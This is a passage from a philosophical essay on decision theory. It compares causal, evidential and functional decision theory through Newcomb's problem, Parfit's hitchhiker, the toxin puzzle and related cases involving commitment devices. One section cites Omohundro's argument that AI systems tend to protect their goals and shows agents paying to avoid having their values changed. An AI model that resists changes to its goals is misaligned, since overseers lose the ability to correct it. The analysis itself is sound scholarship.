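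With $1,000,000 at stake, the bonus agent expects $990,000 from accepting the lock and the equivalent of $1,011,000 from declining it. If the possible prize is $2,000,000, the sums are:

Accept: 0.99 × 2,000,000 = 1,980,000

Decline: 0.01 × 2,000,000 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,021,000

So it accepts, as it would for any prize above about $1.02 million, whereas the restricted agent and the constraint agent refuse however large the prize is.

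One acceptance therefore rules out both a restriction and an absolute constraint. A refusal is less informative, because an agent that turns down the lock when the prize is $10 million might have a restriction or might have a bonus above $9,799,000. Raising the prize won't always settle which it is. If each extra dollar matters less to the agent than the last, there may be a limit to how much any sum of money can matter to it. An agent with a bonus above that limit would refuse any amount of money, so the experimenter would have to offer something else.

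### A lock nobody asked for

Suppose a stranger fits the lock overnight, without asking, before the predictor comes to examine the agent. The restricted agent has no choice to make, so its restriction on options doesn't apply. It wants money, and its prospects have risen from $11,000 to $990,000, so it is delighted. The bonus agent has lost $21,000 by its own reckoning, and would have paid up to that amount to keep the stranger away.

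The constraint agent is as pleased as the restricted agent, because its constraint forbids it to arrange the loss of a gain, and here the stranger arranged the loss. The test therefore identifies agents that value the act of taking the $1,000, but it doesn't distinguish a constraint from a restriction.

If the stranger leaves the key, so that the agent can unlock the box before the predictor arrives, an observer can watch what the agent chooses instead of asking how it feels. The bonus agent unlocks the box. The restricted agent leaves it locked, because unlocking is an ordinary act that would cost it $979,000. This assumes that leaving a lock in place doesn't count as binding oneself. If the restriction covers that too, the agent has to unlock the box and lose $979,000 that it would have been glad to have. The constraint agent raises a similar question about whether letting a loss happen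 counts as arranging it.

### One lock in place of two

An agent that values taking gains should be willing to give up one chance to protect two others. Suppose the agent is to face three Newcomb problems on successive days, with all the predictions still to come. A locksmith offers to lock the clear box on the first day. If the agent refuses, he will lock it on the other two days whether the agent likes it or not. With a bonus of b for each $1,000 that it takes by choice, the agent compares:

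Accept: 990,000 + 2 × (11,000 + b) = 1,012,000 + 2b

Refuse: (11,000 + b) + 2 × 990,000 = 1,991,000 + b

The bonus agent accepts, since b is above $979,000. The money-valuing CDT agent refuses because it would rather have two locks than one. The restricted agent refuses because it doesn't consider accepting. The constraint agent refuses because accepting would mean arranging to forgo a gain now.

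Accepting this lock is much better evidence than refusing it. An agent that takes it after turning down every other lock is protecting something it values. Neither a love of money nor a restriction on its options would produce that choice.

### Timing and belief

If the predictor has already made her prediction, an observer can't tell why an agent refuses a free lock. Accepting it would lose the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing, so all four agents refuse. A payment can make the late offer informative. If someone adds $5,000 for accepting the lock, the money-valuing agent takes it and comes out $4,000 ahead, but the bonus agent accepts only for more than $1,001,000. The restricted agent and the constraint agent refuse at any price.

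The agent must also believe that the lock works. By the same calculation as for doubts about timing, an agent that wants only money refuses a free lock only if it thinks there is less than a 1 in 980 chance that the lock will hold and the predictor will take it into account. Ordinary scepticism is therefore not enough to explain a refusal, though near-certainty that the setup is a trick would be.

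Such an agent could watch a hundred locked players open their boxes. If 99 of them find the million and it then accepts the lock, it valued money all along and had refused because it doubted that locks work. If it still refuses, the observer can offer it a ticket that pays $100 if the next locked player wins. Buying a ticket is an ordinary act, so the restricted agent will pay up to $99 for one, as will the others. If an agent bets this way but still refuses the lock, doubt about locks doesn't explain its refusal, unless it thinks its own case is special. The observer can check that by offering it tickets on players similar to itself.

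### Forfeits and chains

Two other devices separate the restricted agent from the constraint agent. One is the contract under which the agent forfeits $1,001 if it takes both boxes. The contract doesn't remove the agent's choice or change its character, so the restriction doesn't cover it. The restricted agent signs, takes one box the next day and expects $990,000. The constraint agent won't sign, because the contract would wipe out the gain from taking both boxes.

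The other device is a chain that fastens the boxes together, so the agent has to take both. Suppose someone offers the agent $10 to accept it. Since the agent was going to take both boxes anyway, the constraint agent gives up no gain by accepting, and it takes the $10. The restricted agent refuses because the chain would bind it. The bonus agent also refuses, because it would no longer get the $1,000 by its own choice.

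### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that refuses to bind itself can still be sure of $1,000. Refusing is more dangerous in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe with an agent dying in the desert. A driver offers to take the agent to the city if it agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

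Once in the city, a CDT agent that values only money doesn't pay, because the ride is over and paying gains it nothing. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, since it is already safe and handing over $1,000 would only be bad news. Both know this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. Deciding in the desert to pay won't help, because an agent can't sincerely decide to do what it is certain it won't do. The driver detects the lie and drives off.

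If rescue without payment counts as zero, the expected results are:

An agent that will pay: 0.01 × (−1,000,000) + 0.99 × (−1,000) = −10,990

An agent that won't pay: 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

Being an agent that will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is worth $979,010. MacDermott and colleagues' figures give the same value for committing to one-box in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems precisely equivalent, and they wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. One possible explanation they mention is that refusing to pay betrays someone who saved the hitchhiker's life. A CDT agent that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid being ungrateful pays the driver without changing its decision rule.

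The original story gives the agent no way to bind itself, so it doesn't test whether the agent would. Suppose the agent has a phone and can authorise an irrevocable transfer of $1,000 to the driver, to take effect when they reach the city. The money-valuing CDT agent authorises it. The restricted agent and the constraint agent both refuse and are very probably left to die. Either would have paid $1,000 in cash before getting into the car, because that is an ordinary purchase of a ride and forgoes no later gain.

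The bonus agent authorises the transfer, even though it refused the lock. Suppose its $1,000,000 bonus applies to keeping the $1,000 in the city by its own choice. It can collect that bonus only if it gets to the city, and without the transfer its chance of getting there is 1%:

Authorise: −10,990

Refuse: −990,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −980,000

In the first problem, the agent would need a bonus of more than $97.9 million to refuse to bind itself. With two transparent boxes, a bonus of about $989,000 is enough, because the agent can take the $1,000 even when the other box is empty. The two problems are equivalent in monetary terms, but they differ for an agent that values what it does as well as what it gets.

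An FDT agent can also refuse to bind itself, but for a different reason. It pays the driver without a commitment device because it acts as it would have committed itself to act. If the bank charged $50 for the transfer and the driver could already tell that the agent would pay, the agent would decline the service as a waste of money. Someone who saw only that refusal might mistake the FDT agent for the restricted agent. But unlike the agent that declined the lock, an FDT agent pays when it reaches the city, and it one-boxes.

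### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case in which an agent has a strong reason to intend to do something but no reason to do it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You may then change your mind and not drink the toxin.

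A million dollars is worth a day's illness, so you would drink the toxin if you had to. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink. You can't plan to form the intention and drop it after midnight, either, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely but not universally agree that ordinary rational agents couldn't form the intention simply by deciding to.

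Kavka attributes the difficulty to the nature of intentions, which he views as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. People therefore can't intend something merely because they would gain by intending it, and the same is true of belief. On this account, the money-valuing agent and the other three all fail to win the million. Because the puzzle gives them no way to bind themselves, their failure doesn't show whether they would have done so if they could.

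But Kavka's contract forbids several devices that would make good tests if the billionaire allowed them. You might sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire someone to kill you if you don't. These are incentives, like the forfeit at the boxes, so the restricted agent would use them and the constraint agent wouldn't. You might also have a hypnotist implant the intention. That changes your mind directly, so both agents would refuse. If the illness is as bad as losing $1,000, hypnosis is worth $999,000 to an agent that values only money. The bonus agent would turn it down because refusing would be worth $1,000 more to it, assuming that its bonus covers the choice to avoid a day's illness.

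Kavka mentions that the contract permits you to win by promising yourself that you will drink. He thinks this might work for an unusual person who is too proud ever to let herself off such a promise. If the injury to her pride from breaking it would be worse for her than the illness, CDT itself recommends drinking. She knows this at midnight, so she can intend to drink, and she wins because of what she values.

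*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) recommends a promise of this kind, as an example of what the psychologist George Ainslie calls "private side bets". The contract rules out bets with other people, so the agent needs some internal way to create a new reason to drink. The proposal is more likely to work for someone who already cares about keeping her resolutions, because she has something to stake. Someone who doesn't care would first have to change her character so that she does, and the restricted agent never considers such a change.

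### Spohn's early decision

The agents fail in the toxin puzzle partly because they leave the decision until the vial is in front of them. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist can decide earlier, and should therefore drink the toxin and take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976.

Spohn's argument depends on separating a decision from the act that carries it out. The usual causal model of the toxin puzzle contains the drinking, the scan, the reward and how the agent feels afterwards. Spohn adds a variable for the state of belief and desire that leads to a decision, and calls the result a *reflexive* model. If the agent decides only when it faces the vial, its decision comes too late to affect the scan, so it should not drink. But the offer requires a decision before midnight. A decision made by then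 causes both the result of the scan and the drinking, so the agent can compare the consequences of each decision. In Spohn's version, deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, and the agent prefers this to getting neither. It therefore decides to drink, and the next day it drinks without reconsidering, because Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider.

If one removes the decision from this model and keeps only the drinking and the scan, Spohn's method leaves an arrow from the drinking back to the earlier scan. He says this arrow shows only that the two had a common cause, although it looks like backward causation.

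Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Ellery Eells had earlier supposed that some unidentified common cause produced both the prediction and the choice, and that it affected the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. On this model, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its act, and so should take both boxes. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself is the common cause. With a 99% reliable predictor, deciding on one box then brings about an expected $990,000 and deciding on two brings about $11,000, the same figures as for accepting and declining the lock.

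Spohn maintains that this is still CDT, because every arrow in the reflexive model is causal. He would advise a smoker to quit only if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by a route other than smoking, not if smoking were merely evidence of a harmful gene.

Others would classify Spohn's theory differently. MacDermott and colleagues also draw Newcomb's problem with a common cause of the act and the prediction, which they take to be the agent's decision rule. On their definitions, CDT considers changes to the act alone, while FDT considers changes to the decision rule. Spohn's early decision is closer to what FDT evaluates, and Yudkowsky and Soares include his paper in a list of work with similar ideas. Schwarz argues, on other grounds, that certain acts of will or intentions can't be among an agent's options. If so, CDT may not be able to rank an early decision at all.

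The more serious objection is that Spohn's argument presupposes the power to commit oneself. Suppose the agent resolves tonight to drink the toxin. Tomorrow the money is already in the bank, and nothing forces the agent to drink. If it can still reconsider, then under CDT it should not drink, and a good scanner would have detected that the night before. Spohn accepts that an agent who expects to decide again about the same act hasn't really decided. But he thinks people do decide in advance, as when they go to bed with a plan and carry it out in the morning, or settle on a holiday months ahead.

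These examples give Spohn only limited support. A holiday is usually still worth taking when the time comes, so the traveller can carry out the plan without ignoring a better option, which someone who drinks the toxin can't do. Spohn's model shows what a causal decision theorist should decide if it has the power to rule out reconsideration, but not that such an agent has that power.

Newcomb's problem raises a further difficulty, because the agent may first hear about the boxes when standing in front of them. Spohn replies that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have commitments in the same way. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't think it affects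 the toxin puzzle.

Schwarz interprets Spohn as recommending that people bind themselves to one-boxing before they know whether they will ever face the problem. He objects that this policy might lose them money. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would two-box in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but those committed to one-boxing in the original leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. If the demon is also right 99% of the time, the commitment loses $980,000 on average in Newcomb's Revenge and gains $979,000 in the original. Committing is therefore better on average only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge. A commenter on Schwarz's essay replies that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare.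 This is a reasonable reply about human life, but it makes the case for committing depend on which problems the agent expects to face.

If an agent did have Spohn's power, its choice at the boxes would help show which kind of agent it is. The bonus agent would decide early to take both boxes, because that is worth $1,011,000 to it. The restricted agent could decide early to take one box, without a lock or a pill, if its restriction didn't cover such decisions. An agent that refused the lock and still took both boxes would then look more like the bonus agent. But an early decision that rules out reconsideration may itself count as binding oneself. In that case the restricted agent wouldn't consider making one, and would take both boxes too.

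### Where a constraint and a restriction agree

The table assumes that no agent has Spohn's power and that the bonus is $1,000,000. The offer comes before the prediction unless otherwise stated.

| Case | Money-valuing CDT agent | Bonus agent | Constraint agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free lock, $1 million prize | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Free lock, $2 million prize | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
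| Lock fitted by a stranger | Welcomes it | Would pay up to $21,000 to stop it | Welcomes it | Welcomes it |
| One lock in place of two | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Free lock after the prediction | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| $1,001 forfeit for two-boxing | Signs | Declines | Declines | Signs |
| $10 to have the boxes chained together | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
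| Hitchhiker, no device | Probably left behind | Probably left behind | Probably left behind | Probably left behind |
| Hitchhiker, irrevocable transfer | Authorises it | Authorises it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Toxin, Kavka's rules | No prize | No prize | No prize | No prize |
| Toxin, hypnosis allowed | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The constraint agent and the restricted agent differ only over the forfeit and the chain. Both differences disappear if we change the restriction slightly, so that the restricted agent leaves off its list exactly the options that the constraint forbids. It then declines the forfeit and accepts the chain, and the two agents respond the same way to every offer.

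The two agents' attitudes may not distinguish them either. Both welcome the stranger's lock. Both would also be glad if a stranger erased the constraint or the restriction overnight, because they could then accept profitable locks. The constraint agent doesn't object to the erasure because its constraint covers only what it does itself, at the time it acts. An agent that did object would have some further value.

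If the agent follows CDT, the restriction can't be turned into a value by describing it as a desire not to apply the causal calculation to bindings. The agent would have to include that desire in a calculation about the lock, which is what it wants not to do. In a more extreme case that Schwarz describes, an agent wants only to avoid maximising expected utility, and knows this for certain. It arguably gives every option the same expected utility, and so maximises expected utility whatever it does. The restriction is easier to translate into a desire not to *accept* bindings, but that desire is hard to distinguish from the restriction itself.

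If an agent's values are only its dispositions to choose, "it won't" and "it never considers it" describe the same agent. Otherwise, psychological evidence might separate them. If each agent accepted a lock because it misread a form, the constraint agent might feel that it had done something wrong, while the restricted agent would look forward to the money. One could also examine whether each agent weighs the lock and rejects it or never weighs it. Even this might not be decisive, since an agent with a constraint could save time by dropping forbidden options before comparing the rest.

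The agent that declined the lock said it did so because of the $1,000 it could gain the next day. That reason fits the constraint better than the restriction, because the restricted agent doesn't refuse for the sake of tomorrow's gain. But the restricted agent might give the same reason if asked, having noticed that it always declines and looked for an explanation.

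## Whether approving of one's own decision rule counts in its favour

On the evening before the prediction, the money-valuing CDT agent would take a pill that made it a one-boxer. The bonus agent would refuse the pill if its bonus for taking the $1,000 were $1,000,000, so it seems content to go on following CDT. Some critics of CDT think a correct theory should leave its followers content to go on following it, and they reject CDT because it often doesn't. If they are right, the bonus agent's contentment might seem to count in CDT's favour.

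### Changing rules and changing values

An agent that changes only its decision rule keeps the same values. If a CDT agent that values money made itself a one-boxer, it would still want money, so it can treat its rule as a tool and swap it for whichever rule earns more.

An agent deciding whether to change its values has to consider that its later self will pursue something else. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother offers to pay for her child's lunch if the child becomes a vegetarian. Suppose the child wants to eat meat for its own sake, and would rather lose $5,000 than give it up for life. The lunch costs $20. The later vegetarian would be happy with the bargain, but the child is choosing now, and loses $4,980 by its present values.

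The answer changes if the child only wants enjoyable meals. After the change it would enjoy lentils as much as it now enjoys beef, so it would still get what it wants and would save $20. The essay describes the offer as fairly easy to assess, partly because people don't usually value the desire to eat animals for its own sake. It would be harder to assess a change to whatever part of the mind approves further changes.

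The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems tend to protect their goals, and his reasoning applies to agents in general. An agent can foresee that if it loses a goal, it will stop working towards it. Keeping the goal is therefore usually a good way to achieve it, even for an agent that doesn't care about keeping the goal for its own sake.

The argument allows exceptions, because an agent can sometimes get more of what it now wants by coming to want something else. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If Donald only wants to limit the damage, he will pay, so Stormy has good reason to go ahead. If he is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than submit, she will leave him alone. So if he only wants to limit the damage, he has reason to become proud, provided that Stormy will notice. This changes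 what he wants, but he can follow CDT both before and after.

The bonus agent has reason to protect its bonus only in some circumstances. (The agent and the arithmetic are invented.) Suppose a different pill would remove its love of taking the $1,000 but leave CDT in place. If the prediction has already been made and no lock is available, the agent is indifferent to the pill, because its later self will still take both boxes for the money, which earns the bonus by the agent's present values. But if the prediction is still to come and a free lock is available, the later self will accept the lock. The agent would therefore pay up to $21,000 to avoid the pill, just as it would to stop a stranger from fitting the lock.

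### Which agents would keep their rule

Suppose each of the following agents can keep its present rule or install one that always takes a single box, and the predictor will then examine whichever rule the agent has. The figures are in dollars and are based on each agent's own values.

| Rule and values | Keep the rule | Install one-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, money only | 11,000 | 990,000 | Replaces it |
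| CDT, bonus of $500,000 | 511,000 | 990,000 | Replaces it |
| CDT, bonus of $1,000,000 | 1,011,000 | 990,000 | Keeps it |
| FDT, money only | 990,000 | 990,000 | No reason to change |
| FDT, bonus of $1,000,000 | 1,011,000 | 990,000 | Keeps it |

Three of these agents follow CDT, but only one would keep it. Whether an agent approves of its decision rule therefore depends on its values as well as on the rule.

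The bonus agent's approval is also poor evidence for CDT. With a bonus above $979,000, EDT and FDT also recommend two-boxing, so the agent would gain nothing in this problem by switching to either. With a smaller bonus, they recommend one-boxing, and the agent would rather stop following CDT.

An agent may refuse to change a rule without approving of it. The constraint agent and the restricted agent both turn down the one-boxing pill, but both would be glad to learn that a stranger had secretly given it to them. An agent whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first option keeps that rule if the options are called "keep" and "replace", but drops it if they are called "change" and "keep". A very bad rule could include an instruction never to replace it. At most, then, approval could be necessary for a theory to be correct, but not sufficient.

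### The argument that a correct theory endorses its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares make only the weaker claim. They expect an agent following the correct decision theory to endorse using it, whereas an agent following CDT would choose to replace it with Son-of-CDT. They credit CDT with exposing its own flaws, but they don't think such a theory is a strong candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

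One of their examples has the same structure as the case in which the trading system faces ordinary blackmail, but with smaller sums. A blackmailer has a program that will cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays, and she predicts this, so she starts it.

An FDT agent refuses even after the program has started. It compares how agents fare if their decision procedure pays with how they fare if it refuses. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer mistakes an agent that refuses for one that pays. On average, the results are:

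Pay: −1,000

Refuse: −1,000,000e

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's versions, e is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average. An FDT agent that receives a letter by mistake doesn't want to switch to CDT even temporarily, because it reckons that agents that would switch attract more blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in this way in all *fair* problems, meaning those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem.

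Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about information. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because it takes one box only if it can't see the million. An FDT agent takes one box either way and doesn't need the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments are persuasive because of a simpler one about success. They say everyone can agree that it would be good news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wants. They find it strange to suppose that some other theory is correct and that loving parents should therefore hide its textbooks in case she adopts it.

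They think CDT agents go wrong by ignoring too many connections between their acts and the world. When a CDT agent works out what would happen if it took one box, it changes the act and holds the prediction fixed, even if it is certain that the predictor never errs. They think this causes the most trouble in a problem called Death in Damascus.

Death has predicted where a man will be tomorrow, and will be waiting for him there. The man believes that Death's predictions are perfect. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. If he expects to stay, CDT tells him to flee, and if he expects to flee, it tells him to stay. Joyce recommends that such a man deliberate until the two acts look equally good. If p is the man's probability that he will stay, it is also his probability that Death is in Damascus, so the acts are worth:

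Stay: 1,000,000(1 − p)

Flee: 1,000,000p − 1,000

They are equal when p is 50.05%, and each is then worth $499,500. Now someone offers him, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide, he has an even chance of surviving and spends an average of $500 on travel, which also comes to $499,500 before he pays for the coin. By this calculation the coin isn't worth a dollar. Yet he is certain that he will die without it, and he knows that it would give him a 50% chance of living.

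Greene suggests a reply on behalf of CDT. The two acts tie, so the man's real options are to break the tie by a method that Death can foresee, or to pay $1 to break it with a coin toss that Death can't foresee. CDT then recommends the coin, because it is less likely to send him to the city where Death is. This reply depends on how one lists the man's options, which CDT's usual formulas don't specify. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT gives the wrong answer in cases of this kind.

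He also doubts that FDT is defined well enough for its purpose. An FDT agent has to ask what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical supposition, so if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such suppositions, though they note that people do reason about unproved mathematical claims. Until someone provides such an account, the evidence that FDT agents approve of FDT comes from cases in which the answer seems obvious.

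### Rational irrationality

Parfit denied that a theory of rationality must always recommend being rational. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill the man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational. The robber can see that threats no longer influence him, and so has little to gain by carrying them out. Parfit calls this rational irrationality, because it was rational to take the drug but the man's ravings under its influence are still irrational.

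A causal decision theorist can likewise say that taking the one-boxing pill tonight is rational, that leaving the $1,000 behind tomorrow is irrational, and that a theory can imply both without contradiction. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Burgess accepts that inconsistency over time can be rational, as does Joyce, who told them so in a 2015 conversation.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory endorses. The dispute is partly verbal, but Parfit's example shows why one might want to evaluate the man's ravings separately from his decision to bring them about. Otherwise we would have to call the ravings rational merely because he had a good reason to cause them.

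The two cases differ in that the drugged man can't reason, whereas the agent that took the pill can explain lucidly why it leaves the clear box. It might say that agents who leave the box get rich. A causal decision theorist will reply that this is an excellent reason to have become such an agent, but that it doesn't show that the agent gains anything by leaving the box now.

### A standard of right choice and a procedure to follow

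Defenders of CDT often distinguish a *criterion of rightness* from a *decision procedure*. Under CDT's criterion, a decision is rational only if no alternative has better expected effects. A decision procedure is the process an agent uses to decide, such as estimating the effects of each act and choosing the best. Adopting a procedure has effects of its own, so someone who accepts CDT as a criterion may have good reason not to use it as a procedure. For example, on the night before the prediction, abandoning the CDT procedure has better expected effects than keeping it.

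A theory is *self-effacing* if it implies that people should not use it to make decisions. Moral philosophers usually regard this as a fairly weak objection to a theory. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, may be self-effacing, because calculating consequences takes time and people react badly to friends who do it. Few philosophers think this shows that utilitarianism is false.

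Critics of CDT reply that they know the distinction and object to the criterion itself. A utilitarian who adopts rules of thumb still judges them by the welfare they produce. A CDT agent, they argue, can't just add a rule of thumb, because it does best by abandoning CDT at every level, including when choosing which rule to follow. Son-of-CDT, the rule it would adopt instead, treats predictions that the rewrite can affect much as FDT does and treats the rest as CDT does. The critics see no principled reason for that division, and they ask why anyone willing to replace CDT with son-of-CDT wouldn't accept FDT.

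The contrast with utilitarianism is less sharp than this, because a utilitarian would also take a pill that permanently destroyed her concern for total welfare if that would save enough lives. Such offers are rare in ordinary life, but an agent faces one whenever a reliable predictor asks to examine it. The awkwardness of Son-of-CDT is also weak evidence against the criterion, because it shows that the program with the best effects is complicated, and the criterion doesn't imply that this program would be simple.

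Defenders add that CDT, unlike FDT, never recommends an act that the agent knows will make things worse. In their example, known as Bomb, an agent must choose between two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying that she expected the agent to go right. FDT recommends the left-hand box even though the agent knows from the note that it contains a bomb and that taking it means burning to death.

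Supporters of FDT reply that, as the case is described, an agent that goes left will almost never face this situation. Such agents nearly always find no bomb and save $100. By that standard, going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 100 trillion trillion dollars. They add that a CDT agent would agree if asked early enough, and would want to stop obeying the principle of never making things worse.

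In Bomb, no theory can both avoid recommending a known loss and recommend its own use. A theory that never recommends a known loss requires an agent that has read the note to pay the $100, but before the prediction that agent would have preferred to be one that goes left. People who care more about avoiding known losses will keep CDT, and those who think a theory should recommend its own use will reject it. It may also be that no single criterion has every feature people want.

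### Self-approval with values held fixed

If approval varies with values, as the table of agents suggests, an agent's disapproval of CDT may reflect what it wants and have no bearing on the theory. This is an objection to the whole argument, and one can answer it by keeping the agent's values the same and varying only the decision rule.

Meacham develops an idea from Skyrms. He considers every *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to each decision problem an agent might face. A rule is *self-recommending* if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest, given the agent's present beliefs and values.

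He sets aside three sorts of agent, because their rankings would reveal nothing wrong with the rule:

- A woman knows that a coin has landed heads, but she will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She ranks "always bet on heads" above following her rule with poorer information.
- Someone who values the happiness of sentient beings expects to care only about money later. She ranks a lifetime of promoting happiness above following her rule with her later values.
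- An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of the local bar. She ranks going there and not drinking above staying at home, but she should stay at home because she expects to give in.

Neither EDT nor CDT is always self-recommending, even for agents that expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same values and stick to their rule. EDT doesn't recommend itself when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Its followers take both boxes whatever they see, so they usually get $1,000, whereas always taking only the million-dollar box would usually get them the million.

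CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, which Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time at ever shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. Eve gets 1/2 a unit of utility from the first piece, 1/4 from the second, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which costs her 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting this one will not make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she always does better to accept. If she accepts every piece, she ends up with:

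1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

Accepting only the first 100 pieces would have given her almost 1. By CDT's own ranking, that strategy is far better than following CDT.

Nobody in this case predicts Eve's choices, so a causal decision theorist can't say that someone is rewarding irrational people. But the case requires infinitely many choices in a short time, so it might seem too remote to matter. Meacham has another example with only finitely many choices, though he uses it for a different purpose. The man fleeing Death is now halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, tired and thirsty. Either city is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. As he walks towards one city, he grows more confident that Death is there, so CDT tells him to turn round. He wanders back and forth for four hours before he has to settle for the nearer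 city. He could have foreseen this at the start, and would have preferred a strategy of walking straight to either city.

Holding values fixed therefore isn't enough to defend CDT. The bonus agent still ranks CDT highest in Newcomb's problem, but a critic needs only one agent with sensible beliefs and ordinary values who ranks CDT lower. Eve does, and so does the money-valuing agent before the prediction is made. If the bonus agent liked apples, it would fare no better than Eve.

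Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's expulsion from Eden on her inability to bind herself. If she could commit herself to eating only finitely many pieces, then under CDT she should do so, and she would stay in Eden. Meacham replies that a problem in which she can bind herself is a different problem. He argues that omniscience would also be desirable, but its absence doesn't excuse a rule's bad results for agents who lack it. He would accept the excuse about binding if no rule could keep Eve in Eden without it, but some rules can, including one of his own, under which agents act as they would have bound themselves to act.

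Meacham concludes that failing to be self-recommending is a demerit of CDT and a reason to look at alternatives, but that CDT might still be the best theory overall. His own rule also has awkward results, since it would send the alcoholic to the bar. Meacham seems to give the argument the right weight. CDT lacks a feature we would like a decision theory to have, and this isn't because its followers have peculiar values.

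### "Why ain'cha rich?"

An older objection is that causal decision theorists win less money in Newcomb's problem, whatever they think of their own rule. Allan Gibbard and William Harper imagined asking the causal decision theorist "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Their answer was that someone who is good at predicting behaviour has chosen to reward predicted irrationality, so irrational people get the money. Meacham finds this consistent but unsatisfying, because it will persuade only people who already think that one-boxing is irrational. Greene adds that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality as such, because the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone expected to take only that box, including a causal decision theorist who strongly dislikes clear boxes.

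Causal decision theorists have a better reply, which is that followers of EDT also sometimes end up poorer. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees whatever it hears, so it expects to win nine bets, lose one and finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent that hears it will win would rather win $2 than $1, and one that hears it will lose would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to finish $7 behind.

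Greene concludes that neither theory is successful enough. He thinks that once we specify what people want and remove all differences in their abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should count as the most rational. He finds it odd to treat rationality as one more thing that could hold them back. His approach is inspired by the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed a game in which two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. On a standard analysis, they should choose at random, which succeeds half the time. Most people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling thought that the rule that works best is rational because it works best, whatever its justification.

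A contest between decision theories has to exclude rewards for simply holding a particular theory. Greene therefore considers only problems in which the rewards make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the reward depends on a predicted choice. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly restrict their claims to fair problems, though they admit that fairness is hard to define precisely. For example, if someone punishes everyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on acts.

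Schwarz doubts there is a neutral way to decide which problems are fair. If fairness requires the agent's behaviour to be evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do best. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't affect. Schwarz thinks any definition of fairness on which FDT always wins will have been tailored to FDT.

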